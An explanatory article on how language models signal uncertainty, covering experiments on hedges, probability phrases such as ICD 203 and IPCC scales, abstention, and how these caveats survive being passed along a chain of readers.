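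For a random pair of one right and one wrong answer, the models' internal confidence was higher for the right one about 75% to 78% of the time. Participants' estimates were higher for the right one only 59% to 60% of the time, not much better than chance. The models' internal confidence contained information about their errors that their explanations didn't convey.

Participants also overestimated the models' accuracy on the multiple-choice questions, perhaps partly because of how the questions were selected. Steyvers and colleagues spread them across levels of model confidence, so many were hard, and GPT-3.5 got only 55% right. Participants who were used to better answers had no way of knowing the questions were this hard for the model. But the selection can't explain why participants were so poor at telling right answers from wrong ones.

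In a second experiment, the researchers had the models rewrite their explanations at different lengths and say that they were "not sure", "somewhat sure" or "sure". Participants gave higher estimates when the wording was more confident, so people do respond to verbal hedges. They also gave higher estimates when the explanations were longer. The long explanations from GPT-3.5 had a median of 115 words and the short ones 34, but the extra words did not help people recognise errors. The pump model's two reasons may have reassured the analyst in the same way, whether or not they were good. When the manager cut them, the forecast may have become less convincing as well as harder to check.

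The researchers then looked only at cases where the wording happened to match the model's internal confidence, to simulate a faithful model. In those cases, participants' estimates were better calibrated and better separated right answers from wrong ones. But their own answers to the multiple-choice questions did not become more accurate, because most participants knew too little to correct an answer they doubted. Across the multiple-choice experiments, participants chose the model's answer 82% of the time. When they chose a different one, they were right 33% of the time, compared with 39% for the model. A faithful hedge may be more useful in an office, where someone who doubts an answer can ask a colleague who knows the subject.

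Readers also seem to treat an answer with no hedge as a confident one. Zhou and colleagues showed 25 people the openings of an AI's answers to questions about obscure capital cities, and asked whether they would rely on the answer or look it up. They chose to rely on nearly 90% of the answers that opened with an expression of certainty and about the same share of those with plain openings, such as "The answer is", but to look up about 90% of the hedged ones. The experiment was small, but it suggests that deleting "I'm not sure, maybe" from a sentence affects the next reader in much the same way as replacing it with "I'm certain".

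### "I'm not sure" and "It's not clear"

*I'm Not Sure, But* (Kim, Liao and colleagues, 2024) compared first-person hedges, such as "I'm not sure, but it seems", with impersonal ones, such as "It's not clear, but it seems". The 404 participants answered eight difficult yes-or-no medical questions and could use any source they liked. Three groups also saw answers from a fictional AI search engine, which was right on four of the eight questions. In two of those groups, half of the AI's answers began with a hedge, whether or not they were right.

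| | AI, no hedges | AI, first-person hedges | AI, impersonal hedges | No AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gave the same answer as the AI | 80.9% | 74.8%* | 77.6% | 58.4%* |
| Confidence in the AI's answer (1 to 5) | 3.95 | 3.66* | 3.80 | – |
| Willingness to use the system (1 to 5) | 3.25 | 2.91* | 3.36 | – |
| Right answers | 63.9% | 72.8%* | 67.9% | 74.2%* |

(An asterisk marks a statistically significant difference from the group that saw no hedges.)

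First-person hedges restored most of the accuracy that people had lost because of the AI's bad advice, but they also made people less willing to use the system. Villavicencio and colleagues tested numerical scores and highlights on similar medical questions, and none improved accuracy.

The advantage of first-person hedges is less certain than the table suggests, because the two hedged groups did not differ significantly in agreement or accuracy. Within each group, people agreed less with hedged answers than with unhedged ones, but the difference was larger for impersonal hedges (70.9% against 84.7%) than for first-person hedges (73.4% against 79.5%), where the difference could be chance. A system that keeps writing "I'm not sure" may make people warier of all its answers, including those without a hedge.

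The two kinds of hedge also gave people different ideas about the source of the doubt. Participants who saw first-person hedges were more likely to attribute it to the AI's limitations (21%, compared with 7% for impersonal hedges) and less likely to attribute it to a hard question or conflicting information (41%, compared with 52%). Both kinds could mislead a later reader. If the analyst pastes "I'm not sure" into the memo, the manager will think the analyst is unsure. "It's not clear" avoids that problem, but the manager may conclude that nobody could know, even though a call to the customer would settle the matter.

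The hedges in this experiment were no guide to which answers were wrong. They helped because half the AI's answers were wrong and people believed too many of them. When the AI was wrong, a first-person hedge raised people's accuracy from 43.6% to 52.0%, and when it was right, the hedge lowered their accuracy from 92.2% to 89.2%. If an AI is right with probability a, adding such hedges at random helps only when:

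3.0 × a < 8.4 × (1 − a)

So a must be below about 74%. The same calculation for impersonal hedges gives about 57%. These thresholds are rough, because Kim and colleagues treat these breakdowns as exploratory and the estimates have wide margins of error. But they show why hedging every answer could make people less accurate if the model is usually right.

Microsoft's *Linguistic uncertainty expressions*, a guide for designers that draws on this experiment, recommends phrases such as "I am 60% confident that". It also warns that measures against overreliance can backfire, so designers should test them with users.

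### One phrase, many percentages

Words like "probably" also mean different odds to different people. *Words of Estimative Probability* (1964), by the CIA analyst Sherman Kent, describes a 1951 official estimate that called an attack on Yugoslavia "a serious possibility". A State Department official asked Kent what that meant. Kent said the odds were about 65 to 35 in favour of an attack, which alarmed the official, who had assumed they were much lower. Kent then asked the colleagues who had agreed on the wording with him what odds they had meant, and their answers ranged from 20% to 80%.

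Kent proposed giving each phrase a fixed range of probabilities, and some institutions now do this. Intelligence Community Directive 203 (ICD 203) defines the phrases for US intelligence analysts, and the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) has its own scale for climate science.

| Phrase | ICD 203 | IPCC |
|---|---|---|
| Very likely | 80–95% | 90–100% |
| Likely | 55–80% | 66–100% |
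| Roughly even chance / about as likely as not | 45–55% | 33–66% |
| Unlikely | 20–45% | 0–33% |
| Very unlikely | 5–20% | 0–10% |

An intelligence analyst would call an event with a probability of 85% "very likely", but a climate scientist would call it "likely". A language model has learned from both kinds of text, and from many writers who used no scale.

Readers can misread a phrase even when a published scale defines it. David Budescu and colleagues gave people sentences from IPCC reports and asked what probabilities the authors meant. In their 2009 experiment, people's estimates were closer to 50% than the IPCC's scale prescribes, so "very likely" sounded weaker than the authors intended. Interpretations also varied widely, partly with people's views on climate change. A larger study in 2014 found that estimates were also too close to 50% across 24 countries and 17 languages. In both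 studies, printing the numerical range beside the phrase brought people's estimates closer to the scale.

Giving a numeric range for a probability term seems to help readers only if the range is in the same sentence. Wintle and colleagues (2019), in *Verbal probabilities*, tested the ICD 203 terms on 924 people. With no guide, 32% of interpretations matched the standard, compared with 66% when the text gave the range in brackets, as in "very unlikely (5–20%)". Neither a table that readers could click to open nor a note that appeared when they hovered over the phrase helped substantially. A company that explains its model's vocabulary only in a staff handbook should probably expect little improvement.

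Adding a numerical range to a phrase like "likely" corrects how people read it, but doesn't change how the model chose the phrase. If the model writes "likely (55–80%)" as a generic hedge, the range gives a false impression of precision. A safer design would start with a tested percentage and have the software pick the matching phrase.

ICD 203 also tells analysts not to state an event's likelihood and their confidence in the judgment in the same sentence, because readers confuse the two. An analyst might think it very likely that orders will exceed 150 but have low confidence in that judgment because it rests on two unsigned contracts. A manager could easily read "very likely, with low confidence" as a contradiction.

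### When the model declines to answer

Abstention is the strongest hedge, because it leaves no claim for anyone to repeat without the caveat. But a model that is poor at recognising its own errors has to withhold many right answers to avoid giving wrong ones. Yona and colleagues simulated a well-calibrated model that got 25% of its answers wrong. When a random right answer was paired with a random wrong one, the model's confidence was higher for the right one 71% of the time, which is within the range usually reported for factual questions. To cut its errors to 5%, the model had to withhold 52% of its right answers. If both error rates are shares of all questions, then for every 1,000 questions the model would withhold 200 wrong answers and 390 right ones. Even if the 71% figure rose to 85%, the model would have to withhold about 28% of its right answers.

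Yona and colleagues therefore prefer a model that answers and hedges, since the reader then still gets the 390 right answers. That works well for the first reader, but someone further along the chain may delete the hedges, and the 200 wrong answers will then look like all the others. The more often people forward a model's answers without checking them, the stronger the case for abstaining.

Abstaining also changes how people treat the advice they do get. *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues, 2026) tested this in a judge-advisor experiment with eight personal finance decisions, such as choosing a credit card. Half of the participants, chosen at random, always got advice from the AI. The rest saw "No advice available." on two of the first six decisions. They had read that the AI would advise when its input was likely to help, but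 the researchers picked the two decisions at random. Everyone received advice on the last two decisions. The researchers analyzed data from 455 people and counted as "experts" the quarter or so who rated their own financial skills highest.

| | AI always advised | AI sometimes abstained |
|---|---|---|
| Self-rated experts who accepted the later advice | 38.2% | 53.3% |
| Other participants who accepted it | 73.4% | 68.1% |
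| Mental burden, self-rated experts (1 to 5) | 2.64 | 2.14 |
| Mental burden, other participants (1 to 5) | 2.81 | 2.81 |

Abstention made self-rated experts more receptive to advice than it made other participants, a statistically significant difference. The other participants became less receptive, but that drop could be chance. People's responses to abstention depended on how good they thought they were, and their actual accuracy before seeing advice did not predict those responses.

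Abstention seems to have kept experts from losing interest. Among those whose first choice was poor, acceptance of the AI's advice fell from 57% to 41% over the session when the AI always advised. When it sometimes abstained, acceptance was 61% before the first abstention and 67% afterwards. Experts in that group also made better final decisions, though this result was exploratory.

Wolczynski and colleagues attribute the effect on experts to a lighter mental burden, because a person who is sure of their own view has to work to reconcile it with every piece of advice. By their estimate, though, the lighter burden accounts for only about 2 of the 15 percentage points by which acceptance increased. The AI that always advised may also have annoyed people sometimes, because it recommended a different option even to those who had already made a good choice, while the other version abstained. The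 researchers found no sign that experts who met more disagreement became less receptive, but they did not include a group whose extra advice was always useful.

The AI's advice in this experiment was always sound, so accepting more of it could only help. With an overconfident model, occasional abstention might lead a sceptical sales veteran to accept more of its errors. Abstention could also hide the model's uncertainty from the rest of the chain. If the model declines to forecast pump orders and the analyst writes an unaided guess of 150 in the memo, the manager won't know that the question was too hard for the model unless the analyst mentions it.

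### Which wording suits a chain

Words are easier than numbers to repeat in conversation, and they suit cases where nobody has a tested percentage. But they are vaguer, and people who retell an answer often drop them, just as they often drop percentages.

A verbal hedge can make a forecast sound less certain if people pass it on, or more certain if they drop it. Suppose the model is 90% sure and the analyst writes "very likely". The manager takes this to mean about 75% and writes "likely", which the director takes to mean 65%. If the manager had deleted the phrase instead, the director might have treated the forecast as close to certain. If everyone had copied the percentage, the director would have read 90%. These numbers are invented, but the drop to 65% follows from the pull towards 50% in Budescu's experiments, and the near-certainty follows from the trust that people placed in plain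 statements.

A hedge informs readers only if some answers don't have one, so hedging every answer doesn't help. In another invented example, a model gives 100 answers and 20 are wrong. If it writes "probably" before every answer, an analyst with time to check 30 has to pick at random and will find about six errors. If it hedges only 30 answers, and 15 of those are wrong, the analyst can check those 30 and find 15 errors. Readers may also come to see constant hedging as legal protection. A few participants in Kim and colleagues' experiment already thought the AI hedged to avoid responsibility.

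Choosing what to hedge matters more in long answers. *U-Lens* (2026), a study of tools for managing uncertainty in long AI responses, points out that readers still have to work out which uncertain parts matter for their task. A hedge on the contracts could change the budget, whereas one on the history of the pump market only distracts the analyst.

Hedges would be more useful if they also gave the reason for the doubt, because a bare "I'm not sure" doesn't show the analyst how to resolve it. Yona and colleagues note that a model may be unsure because the question is ambiguous or because it lacks knowledge, and that these call for different wording. The analyst can respond to "Do you mean calendar year or financial year?" by clarifying the question, and to "I have no data on the contract talks" by asking the sales department.

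The doubt could also be part of the forecast, as in "about 163 pumps if both contracts renew, about 130 if one doesn't" (the second figure is invented). People who pass on a forecast keep predictions better than doubts, so a doubt worded this way may be more likely to reach the director. This is untested, and a manager who wants a single figure could still cut the second half of the sentence.
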